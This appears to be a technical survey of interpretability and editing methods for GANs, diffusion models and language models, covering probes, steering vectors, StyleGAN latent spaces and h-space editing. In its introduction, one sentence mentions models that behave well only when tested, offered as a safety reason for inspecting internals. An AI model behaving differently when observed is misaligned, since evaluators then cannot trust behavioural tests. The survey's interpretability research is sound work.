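# Methods for analysing and editing internal representations in transformer and diffusion-based generative models

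## Generative models and their internal representations

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from a large set of examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as text, images, sound or video. For each input, the network computes a long series of intermediate vectors, called activations, at different layers and positions. Engineers don't assign meanings to the numbers in these vectors, but many of them vary with recognisable properties of the text or image. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers working on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator, learned to find directions in the network's internal space and move along them to make a face older or add a smile while leaving the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. Researchers have since applied these methods to diffusion models, language models and models that handle both text and images. How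 well the methods work in these models depends on the architecture, because each type of model stores its internal state in a different place and updates it differently.

People want access to this state for several reasons. One is image editing, where the aim is to change one thing in a picture, often a real photograph, and keep everything else. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for the first step, finding the internal code or starting noise from which a model reproduces the photograph. Another reason is to learn what a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jeffrey Elman was already analysing the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991, to follow how they changed with each word of a sentence. The same survey also gives a safety reason. Behavioural tests alone can miss a model that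 behaves well only when tested, so researchers hope to check its internal workings and correct any faults they find.

### GAN generators

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and computes an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to tell real images from generated ones, and adjusts G to produce images that D rates as real. After training, only G is needed, and it generates an image in a single pass.

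Editing is convenient because the vector z determines the whole image and the generator has no second pass that could undo a change. Such vectors form a latent space, a space of internal vectors from which a model produces its output and in which people can make edits. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two points in z-space and obtained a series of handwritten digits that gradually changed from one into the next. Later generators, including StyleGAN2, have more than one latent space.

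### Diffusion models with a U-Net

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it a little at a time. To train one, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed each training image x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the image has nearly vanished at high t. The network receives xₜ and t, and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. Each pass is a denoising step, and Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps with the same network weights throughout.

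Their denoiser was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image to a small feature map and then expands it again. The deepest and spatially smallest feature map is called the bottleneck. Skip connections carry features directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half, so fine detail does not have to pass through the bottleneck. As a result, the bottleneck never holds everything the output depends on.

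Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made the process cheaper by first compressing images with an autoencoder and running the diffusion in the compressed space. They also gave the U-Net a general way to take in a prompt, which the Stable Diffusion models use. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. In cross-attention, each position in the image computes a query vector Q, each word supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes

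Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The products in QKᵀ score how well each image position matches each word. The softmax turns the scores for one position into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the average of the word values under those weights. A position in the upper part of a portrait may in this way take most of its information from the word "hat". The step number t takes a different route: in Stable Diffusion 1, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the network adds it in as a vector inside the convolutional blocks.

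Most text-to-image systems then exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without the condition c, by dropping c at random during training. At each denoising step they ran it both ways and combined the two noise predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x)

The same expression equals ε(x, c) + w · (ε(x, c) − ε(x)). It starts at the conditional prediction and moves further from the unconditional one, by w times their difference. Higher w gives images that fit the condition better and vary less. The method is a form of steering with a difference vector, applied to the network's output rather than to a hidden layer. Every step produces two sets of activations, so anyone editing them must choose which to change.

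An activation in a diffusion model is identified by its layer, image position and denoising step. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, tracked activations in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net at six points along a 50-step run. A linear prediction from the previous point accounted for 67% of the variance at the later points. Neighbouring points therefore share much of their content, but about a third of the variance is new or at least not linearly predictable, so a direction measured at one step may not fit another.

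### Autoregressive transformers

Most language models are autoregressive transformers. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, append it to the text and run again on the longer text. Each token enters as a vector h₀. Every layer then adds to that vector twice, first from an attention module and then from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified:

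mₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = mₗ + MLP(mₗ)

The running vector h at each position is the residual stream. Attention follows the formula given above, except that queries, keys and values all come from the text itself, and each position collects information from itself and earlier positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it wider, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original width. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the sampler uses these scores to pick the next token.

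The stream at any layer is the input vector plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added, which is why researchers find transformers comparatively easy to intervene in. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, it enters the same sum as the layers' own contributions, and all later layers receive it. (The equations leave out a normalisation that rescales the stream before each module, so the effect of an added vector depends somewhat on the size of the stream.) Researchers can add a vector in many places. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 vectors of that length.

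### Diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer keeps the denoising loop but replaces the U-Net with a transformer. William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced the design in 2023. It cuts the noisy latent image into small patches and treats each patch as a token with its own residual stream. The tokens pass through a stack of transformer layers, and the last layer turns each token's vector into a noise prediction for its patch. Newer versions process the prompt as a second stream of tokens alongside the image tokens.

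Methods from language models transfer naturally to a diffusion transformer, since it has a residual stream to add vectors to. However, the stream has the same width and number of positions from the first layer to the last, so there is no bottleneck and no obvious layer at which to look for a compact description of the image. The many denoising steps also still complicate analysis.

### Probes, principal components and steering vectors

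A direction is a vector in a latent or activation space along which one property of the output changes. Researchers look for directions in several ways.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a constant and answers yes if the result is positive. Its score counts only on examples that played no part in its training. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels: it finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and leaves the researcher to work out what each of them corresponds to. The difference of means does use labels, but requires no training:

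v = (average activation on examples with the property) − (average activation on examples without it)

Any such v can serve as a steering vector, which means a vector added to activations during generation to change the output without changing the weights. The rule is

h' = h + a·v

where a is the steering strength. A negative a pushes the other way. Strengths from different papers are hard to compare, because they depend on the length of v. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used the raw difference of means and tried strengths from 0.5 to 5. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, first scaled their vector to length 1 and then went up to 150.

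Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Three formal sentences give the activations (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three casual ones give (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the difference is v = (3, 1). If a linear probe has learned the score "first number minus 2.5", with a positive score meaning formal, it classifies all six sentences correctly.

The casual activation (0, 1) scores −2.5. With a = 0.5 it becomes (1.5, 1.5) and scores −1, which is still casual. With a = 1 it becomes (3, 2) and scores +0.5, so the probe now classifies it as formal. PCA on the same six points, without the labels, gives a first component proportional to (1, 0.44), about five degrees away from v. The two directions are this close only because formality happens to be the largest difference among these six sentences. If the sentences had differed more in length than in tone,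 the first component would have followed length.

### Reading a property and controlling it

In the example, steering changed the probe's answer, but the model may not write formally as a result, because its output depends on what the later layers do with the vector. Suppose they set the tone by computing "first number minus three times the second". This gives −3 for both the original activation (0, 1) and the steered activation (3, 2), so the output stays the same even though the probe's answer has switched from casual to formal. A successful probe shows that a property can be read, meaning predicted from activations. It does not show that the property can be controlled by intervening on those activations to change what the model produces.

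Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, that separated two kinds of prompt but did not work as a control on the model's wagers. The prompts differed in whether a gain or loss in a story was already settled or still open, which affects how much people will gamble next. Walsh and Barkett computed the direction as a difference of means from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it separated settled from open cases on new prompts. They then added it at several strengths while the model chose a wager. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 Swiss francs at strength +50 and by 12 at −50, but it would have moved in opposite directions if the direction controlled the wager.

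The gap matters more when the property is an error someone wants to fix. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a medical hazard. The model's answers caught 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time. The best steering result corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but turned 4 correct detections into misses. The AUROC probably overstates how well the model represents hazards, because the two groups of cases came largely from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would already score about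 0.83.

Such failures may occur because the direction also carries something the model needs. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a modest gain over the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. Liu tested 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 questions, and none improved the answers. About 88% of the direction coincided with a general difference between correct and incorrect reasoning, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A related probe could still flag doubtful answers for the model to withhold, and did so somewhat better than the usual measures of uncertainty.

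In other cases, the direction used to detect a property can also be used to control it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses PCA to find a direction that separates languages inside a model. Adding this direction reliably switches the output language, though the best layer for doing so differed between models. Removing it did not erase the model's representation of language, so it may be one of several directions that can be used this way.

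Steering can also work when a decoding method fails to find the answer in a model's activations. Nadaf tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, on six language models, for a total of 72 combinations. To decode the activations, Nadaf used the "logit lens", applying the model's own unembedding matrix to earlier layers and checking whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In 10 combinations, steering worked although the lens almost never found the answer at any layer. In 3 others, the lens found the answer but steering could not produce it. The count of 10 depends on the decoding method, since a small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of those combinations. No decoder Nadaf tried could find it in the other 5.

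## Finding attribute directions in StyleGAN2

Researchers first changed single attributes in GAN images by adding and subtracting the generator's input vectors. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a convolutional generator known as DCGAN. They borrowed an experiment from work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) reproduces one of their examples:

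z(man with glasses) − z(man without glasses) + z(woman without glasses)

The generator produced an image of a woman with glasses from the resulting vector. Each term was the average of the vectors for three generated faces, because arithmetic on single faces gave unstable results. Subtracting the second term from the first gives a difference of means, and this direction worked on women although it was computed only from images of men.

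Radford and colleagues also removed windows from a set of generated bedroom images. They drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated bedrooms and trained a linear probe to distinguish activations inside the boxes from activations elsewhere. Then they deleted all 200 feature maps to which the probe gave a positive weight. Bedrooms generated without these feature maps mostly had no windows, and other objects filled the space.

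Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for much smaller sets of feature maps, which they call units, in a later generator, Progressive GAN. They enlarged a unit's map to the size of the image, kept the area above a threshold, and compared it with the area that a segmentation network marked as, say, a table. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables and responded to tables of many shapes and colours. Units that matched objects were common in the middle layers and almost absent from the first. The last layers mostly had units for edges, materials and colours.

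A match of this kind is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also set units to zero or to a fixed high value and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Zeroing 20 of a layer's 512 units, a different set for each type of object, removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished, perhaps because the training photographs of conference rooms nearly always contain them. Raising the units for doors added a door to a building, in a style that suited the building, but did nothing in the sky, where later layers suppressed the signal. Later layers can therefore cancel an edit even in a generator that runs only once per image.

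The same technique repaired faulty images. A person took about ten minutes to identify 20 units that were most active where images had visible flaws. Zeroing them improved the FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units gave 43.17. The test used images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain on ordinary output was probably smaller.

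### The spaces Z, W, W+ and S

In Progressive GAN, the vector z enters at the first layer and nowhere else. StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2 start from a constant instead and feed a code into every layer, after transforming it twice:

z → w → s → image

The vector z holds 512 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns it into w, which also has 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator then multiplies w by its own matrix A and adds a constant vector b. The result, s = Aw + b, contains the layer's style parameters, one for each channel (feature map).

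Z and W are the spaces of all z and all w. Normally every layer receives the same w, but a user can give each of the 18 layers its own w. The space of all such sets of 18 codes is W+, which has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions. The style parameters of all layers together make up S, or StyleSpace, which has 9,088 dimensions in a generator of 1024 × 1024 images. Of these, 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 act on side layers that turn feature maps into colours.

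The mapping network helps because z has to follow a normal distribution, which leaves no region empty. Suppose the training photographs contain no children with wrinkles. Every z must still produce a plausible face, so the mapping from z to images has to curve to avoid that combination, and neither age nor wrinkles can follow a straight line throughout the space of z. The distribution of w is learned, so it may have a gap where wrinkled children would be. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, argues that training favours a W in which attributes follow straighter lines, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code.

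In StyleGAN2, each style parameter multiplies the convolution weights applied to a particular input feature map. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) calls this modulation, and most layers follow it with a demodulation step that rescales the weights. Changing one number in s therefore strengthens or weakens one feature map in one layer, whereas changing one number in w alters the style parameters of every layer.

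### Supervised directions: InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN, which finds a direction for an attribute someone has named in advance. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each with a classifier for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a flat plane in a space with many dimensions. The direction is the hyperplane's normal n, the unit vector at right angles to it, and the edit is

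z' = z + αn

The hyperplanes for Progressive GAN correctly classified at least 95.6% of the extreme examples held back from training. Across the other 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Some of these errors may come from the attribute classifier, which is unreliable on cases such as middle-aged faces. Edits that moved a code more than about 5 from the boundary produced faces that no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so these edits take the code outside the region the generator was trained on.

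Directions for different attributes can overlap. In Progressive GAN, the age and gender directions had a cosine similarity of 0.49, and making a woman older tended to make her male as well. InterFaceGAN corrects this by projecting the second attribute out of the first:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

Subtracting the gender component from the age direction gives n(age) − 0.49·n(gender). Its dot product with n(gender) is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so a step along it doesn't change the code's distance from the gender boundary. In Shen and colleagues' examples, faces edited this way grew older and kept their gender. The overlaps between directions closely followed correlations in the training photographs, where older men wore glasses more often than other people. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, measured the side effects of edits by scoring faces again after each one. A step along the glasses direction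 in Progressive GAN raised the glasses score by 0.24 and the male score by 0.37.

StyleGAN's W space separated attributes and preserved identity better than Z. Editing age changed identity by 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. Projection does almost nothing in W because the directions there are already nearly orthogonal. But orthogonal directions can still be entangled in the image, and making a face older in W tended to add glasses. According to Shen and colleagues, StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses but is orthogonal to the glasses direction.

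Shen and colleagues also varied the code at only some layers to find which layers affected each attribute. Pose depended mostly on layers 0 and 1, gender on layers 2 and 3, and smiling on layers 2 to 5. Layers 8 to 17 had almost no effect on any of the five attributes.

### Unsupervised directions: GANSpace and SeFa

InterFaceGAN needs a classifier for every attribute, so it can't find anything nobody thought to label. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, removed this requirement with PCA. They sampled a million vectors z, computed w for each and took the principal components of the results. With the components as the columns of a matrix V, an edit is

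w' = w + Vx

where the user sets the numbers in x with sliders. The computation took about two minutes for StyleGAN2. For faces, the first 100 of the 512 components covered 85% of the variance in w, and the remaining ones made only small adjustments to shape and tone. In all the models they examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout appeared only among the first 20 or so.

A single component often changed several attributes. One of the largest components changed both head rotation and gender. Härkönen and colleagues reduced this mixing by applying the component only at the first three layers, which gave a purer rotation. Another component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but it controlled lighting more cleanly when they left out the first five layers.

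BigGAN, a generator for the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection, has no W, and PCA on z itself would be useless because z varies equally in all directions. Härkönen and colleagues therefore computed the components at BigGAN's first linear layer. They then looked for the direction u in z-space that best matched each component:

u = argmin Σⱼ ‖u·xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

Here zⱼ is the j-th sampled code and xⱼ is its coordinate along the component. Users can add the resulting direction to the input, although the component came from a hidden layer.

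Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, dispensed with samples too. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first step that acts on the latent code, y = Az + b. If z moves by αn, then y moves by αAn, whatever z was. SeFa looks for the unit vectors n that make this change as large as possible:

maximise ‖An‖² subject to nᵀn = 1

Setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAn = λn, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and those with the largest eigenvalues are the directions with the largest effect. For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then AᵀA has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. A step of length 1 along (1, 1)/√2 moves y by 3, while the same step along (1, −1)/√2 moves it by 1, so SeFa ranks (1, 1)/√2 first. In StyleGAN, A stacks the matrices that turn w into style parameters at the layers the user wants to study.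 The calculation takes less than a second. SeFa does not change the weights, though later researchers have edited StyleGAN2's weights directly.

SeFa and GANSpace are similar methods. *OptGAN* (2022) shows that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, while GANSpace applies PCA to sampled codes. When Shen and Zhou compared them on StyleGAN faces, users judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better in 59% of cases.

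Both methods are better at finding directions that cause large changes than ones that cause small changes. In Progressive GAN, SeFa did nearly as well as InterFaceGAN on pose and gender, but it found no direction for glasses, which alter too little of the output to rank highly. Its closest match was the gender direction, which raised the glasses score by 0.09 and the male score by 0.55. InterFaceGAN, which uses labels, found a better glasses direction, though this also changed gender.

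### StyleSpace

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, asked whether single coordinates of StyleGAN2's spaces already correspond to single attributes, without any search for directions. They generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with 40 classifiers and kept the 31 attributes that occurred often enough. For each attribute they then trained a model to predict the label from the latent code, using only the clearest 2% of examples at either end. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, describe the result:

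- Disentanglement is the degree to which each coordinate captures at most one attribute.
- Completeness is the degree to which each attribute depends on at most one coordinate.
- Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

| Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

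W and S are almost equally informative, so the advantage of S lies in how the information is arranged. S also scored higher than W+ in a separate comparison on different images, with disentanglement of 0.63 against 0.54 and completeness of 0.81 against 0.64. These scores rate individual coordinates, so a low score for W doesn't rule out clean directions that combine many coordinates. They also measure how well attributes can be read from the coordinates, not how well editing the coordinates controls the attributes.

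Wu and colleagues tested control by looking for channels that affect only one part of the image. For each channel, they computed a gradient map, which marks the pixels that change most when the channel's style parameter changes, and compared it with a segmentation into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region overlapped most with the map in most of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often as any other region. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels were locally active, mostly in the middle layers. Of these, 34.9% affected clothes and 21% affected hair. None of the 3,040 colour channels had a local effect.

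Changing one of these channels usually changed one small feature of the image. For example, four channels for the ear separately controlled its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. Researchers later transferred StyleSpace controls to diffusion models.

Finding the channel for a named attribute takes few examples. Wu and colleagues measured how far each example's style parameters lie from the average over all generated images, in units of each channel's standard deviation. They then ranked channel u by

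θᵤ = |μᵤ| / σᵤ

where μᵤ is the mean of these differences over the examples and σᵤ their spread. A channel that is 2 units above average in nearly every grey-haired face, with a spread of 0.5, scores 4. One with the same mean and a spread of 2 scores only 1, because it differs too much from one grey-haired face to the next.

Using 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues found at least one single channel that controlled the attribute cleanly for 16 of them. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel was correct. They then repeated the search for sideburns, smiling and grey hair with 10, 20 or 30 examples. With 20 examples, and a search limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face, a correct channel ranked in the top five more than 92% of the time. InterFaceGAN uses about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples, which a classifier labels automatically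 if one exists for the attribute. If none exists, collecting 20 pictures takes far less human work.

The other 10 attributes, including "young" and "chubby", had no clean channel. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had its own channel, and making a face look younger means changing several of these attributes together.

Wu and colleagues also compared the three methods by their side effects on other attributes. They shifted a target attribute by a fixed amount, divided the change in each other attribute's classifier score by that score's usual spread, and averaged the results. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single StyleSpace channels caused smaller side effects than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN at every strength tested. All three attributes are among the 16 with a clean channel, so the comparison somewhat favours StyleSpace.

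### GAN inversion

All these edits start from a latent code, and a photograph doesn't come with one. Inversion has to supply one, w*:

w* = argmin L(G(w), x)

Here x is the photograph, G the generator and L a measure of the difference between two images, computed from their pixels or from another network's features. One approach, optimisation, starts from some code and improves it step by step for each photograph. Another trains an encoder, a network that maps a photograph directly to a code. Shen and colleagues needed about three minutes per image with optimisation and less than a tenth of a second with an encoder, but optimisation kept more of the person's identity and fine detail.

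StyleGAN2 is easier to invert because its training includes a penalty that encourages a step of a given length in W to change the image by about the same amount wherever the step starts. *StyleGAN-induced data-driven regularization for inverse problems* (Conmy, 2021) uses StyleGAN2 to reconstruct images partly for this reason.

A code can reproduce a photograph well and still be hard to edit. When Wu and colleagues optimised codes in each space, S gave the most accurate reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W, but later edits looked most natural in W and least natural in S. Optimising in W adjusts only 512 numbers, which often isn't enough to match an unusual face, whereas optimising in S adjusts thousands of style parameters independently and can reach combinations that no w would produce. The generator may still output the right picture from such a code, but its training didn't cover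 the codes around it, so the usual edits produce artefacts.

Wu and colleagues compromised by training an encoder that outputs codes in S, then running only 50 steps of optimisation instead of a few thousand. They believe the encoder gives the photograph a code near those the generator normally uses, and that the few extra steps restore detail without moving the code far. The edited photographs they show have no obvious artefacts.

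Choosing a different latent space doesn't help if the generator never learned to make the required image. When Shen and colleagues inverted photographs with Progressive GAN, it tended to return a Western-looking face even when the person was Asian.

### Limits of the directions

Most of these results come from generators that each produce one kind of picture, and the cleanest come from faces. The face photographs were aligned before training, and Härkönen and colleagues found no component that moved a face sideways, presumably because the training data contained no off-centre faces. In Wu and colleagues' bedroom model, only 7.8% of feature-map channels were locally active, compared with 30.9% for faces. BigGAN covers far more subjects, but a direction's meaning can depend on the category. For example, one component that made images bluer suggested winter in some categories and night in others.

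The directions also retain correlations from the training pictures, even after layer-by-layer adjustment. In GANSpace, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it look more like a family car moved it to woods or city streets. The wrinkle control had no effect on a child's face, and the make-up control had little or no effect on men's faces.

Härkönen and colleagues named their components by eye while moving sliders. Wu and colleagues also used their own judgement to decide which local channels were meaningful, and they judged 6 of the 20 most localised channels for the eyes to be meaningful.

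Such judgements depend on which images a person looks at. In a test of Bau and colleagues' method, people saw the 20 images that most strongly activated one living-room unit, and they labelled it "sofa". The automatic method, which used 1,000 images, labelled the same unit "ceiling".

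## Editing U-Net diffusion models at the bottleneck

A StyleGAN2 edit changes a code that determines almost everything about the image before the generator runs. A U-Net diffusion model has no such code. The closest equivalent is the starting noise x_T, which for a 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, as many as the image. With the standard sampler, the image also depends on the fresh noise that every later step adds.

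Simple changes to this noise don't produce sensible edits. In an example from *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2024), changing the prompt from a horse in the mud to a zebra in the snow altered the picture's layout, even with all the noise kept fixed. Flipping the noise gave a completely different image instead of a flipped one. Finding directions in the starting noise, x_T, also takes many labelled examples. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues needed more than 200 to compute a smile direction in x_T as a difference of means, but only a few at the U-Net's bottleneck.

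### DDIM sampling and inversion

Editing a photograph requires a sampler that can also run backwards. Most researchers use DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2020. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so x_T alone determines the image. Each step uses the predicted noise ε twice:

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

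P is the model's current estimate of the finished image. D adds back the amount of noise that the next, slightly cleaner state should contain.

Solving the same equations for xₜ gives the inversion rule, with αₜ = ᾱₜ / ᾱₜ₋₁:

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + (√(1 − ᾱₜ) − √(αₜ − ᾱₜ)) · ε(xₜ)

The rule is circular, because computing xₜ requires the network's prediction for xₜ. In practice, people use the prediction for xₜ₋₁ instead and accept a small error at every step.

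Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, measured how these errors affect the recovered noise in six diffusion models. They generated images from known noise, inverted them and compared the recovered noise with the original. In the original noise, where neighbouring pixels are independent, the 20 strongest correlations within small patches averaged about 0.04. In the recovered noise, they averaged between 0.045 and 0.50, depending on the model. The recovered noise was also too uniform where the image was smooth, as in a plain sky. For one model trained on ImageNet photographs, its standard deviation was 0.53 in smooth areas and 0.66 elsewhere, instead of 1.

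Most of the error in smooth areas came from the first 10% of inversion steps. Edits that started from the recovered noise were weaker, especially in those areas. Replacing the first inversion steps with ordinary random noising removed the correlations in the recovered noise without making reconstructions worse. Even without this change, DDIM inversion usually reproduces a photograph closely, which GAN inversion often fails to do. This makes it a good starting point for editing, although it doesn't provide a space in which to make the edits.

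### Asyrp and h-space

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) proposed the U-Net bottleneck as a semantic latent space. They call the bottleneck features over all denoising steps h-space, and their editing method Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process.

The asymmetry is meant to solve a problem with shifting the predicted noise. Suppose ᾱₜ = 0.5 and ᾱₜ₋₁ = 0.505. Adding 1 to a number in ε lowers √ᾱₜ₋₁ · P by 0.711 and raises D by 0.704, so xₜ₋₁ changes by only −0.007. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the two terms cancel an edit, and they therefore change only P:

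xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(ε(xₜ | hₜ + Δhₜ)) + Dₜ(ε(xₜ | hₜ))

Here ε(xₜ | hₜ + Δhₜ) is the noise prediction after adding Δhₜ to the bottleneck hₜ. The full change of −0.711 now reaches the next state. Each edited step requires two passes through the U-Net, one with the shift and one without.

The cancellation argument is weaker than it seems. In an ordinary DDIM step, the same small factor of −0.007 multiplies the entire noise prediction, yet sampling still turns noise into an image because the effects of many steps add up. A shift that pushes in the same direction at every step can add up too. Haas and colleagues confirmed this by adding their directions to both terms. After they adjusted the strength, the results looked very similar to Asyrp's. Asymmetric injection therefore mainly amplifies an edit, and it requires a second pass.

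To find Δh for a named attribute, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common vector space. They took the difference ΔT between the CLIP vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and the difference ΔI between those for the edited and original P. The training loss is

L = λ₁ · (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ₂ · |P(edited) − P(original)|

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The first term rewards changes that point from "face" to "smiling face", and the second penalises any other change. A small network with two convolutional layers learns to output Δhₜ from hₜ and t, while the U-Net's weights stay fixed. Training on 1,000 images took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

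The shift is applied only in the early steps, when the main content of the picture forms. For a smile, Kwon and colleagues applied it from step 1,000 down to step 513. Larger changes needed more steps, so turning a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait continued to step 321. For faces, they turned random noise back on for roughly the last 170 steps because it improves fine detail.

They also trained shifts at other layers. Shifts at the U-Net's first six layers produced hardly any visible change, and those at layers after the ninth produced severe artefacts. Shifts at the layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune.

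### Evidence for the properties of h-space

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has four properties, including homogeneity and linearity. Homogeneity means that one shift has the same effect on different images. The average of the shifts for 20 images worked almost as well on other images as shifts computed individually. Linearity means that scaling a shift scales the change. A negative multiple of the smile shift reduced the smile, although training had covered only positive multiples, and shifts for youth and sadness could be added together.

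They use "robustness" to mean that shifts leave the image realistic. A random shift as large as the smile shift made small changes to a face, whereas a comparable random shift to the predicted noise badly distorted it. Finally, they found the shifts consistent across steps. A single vector, averaged over both images and editing steps, gave similar results to a separate vector for each step.

Most of this evidence consists of example images. Consistency has the weakest support, because the shift at each step grew more distant from the average vector as denoising went on. The average vector also produced small unwanted differences, such as in hair. Kwon and colleagues preferred separate shifts for changes outside the training data, such as a Pixar style.

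Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. People preferred Asyrp in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, and in 63% for styles absent from the training data. DiffusionCLIP had no published weights for the two expressions, so Kwon and colleagues trained those versions themselves. DiffusionCLIP preserved the layout of faces slightly better, scoring 91.4% for smiles against Asyrp's 89.0%, although a real smile has to change the layout a little.

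Asyrp seldom changed a picture's overall style or the objects around its main subject. But the bottleneck does hold information about style. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), bottleneck activations from works by different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels shown.

### PCA and labelled directions in h-space

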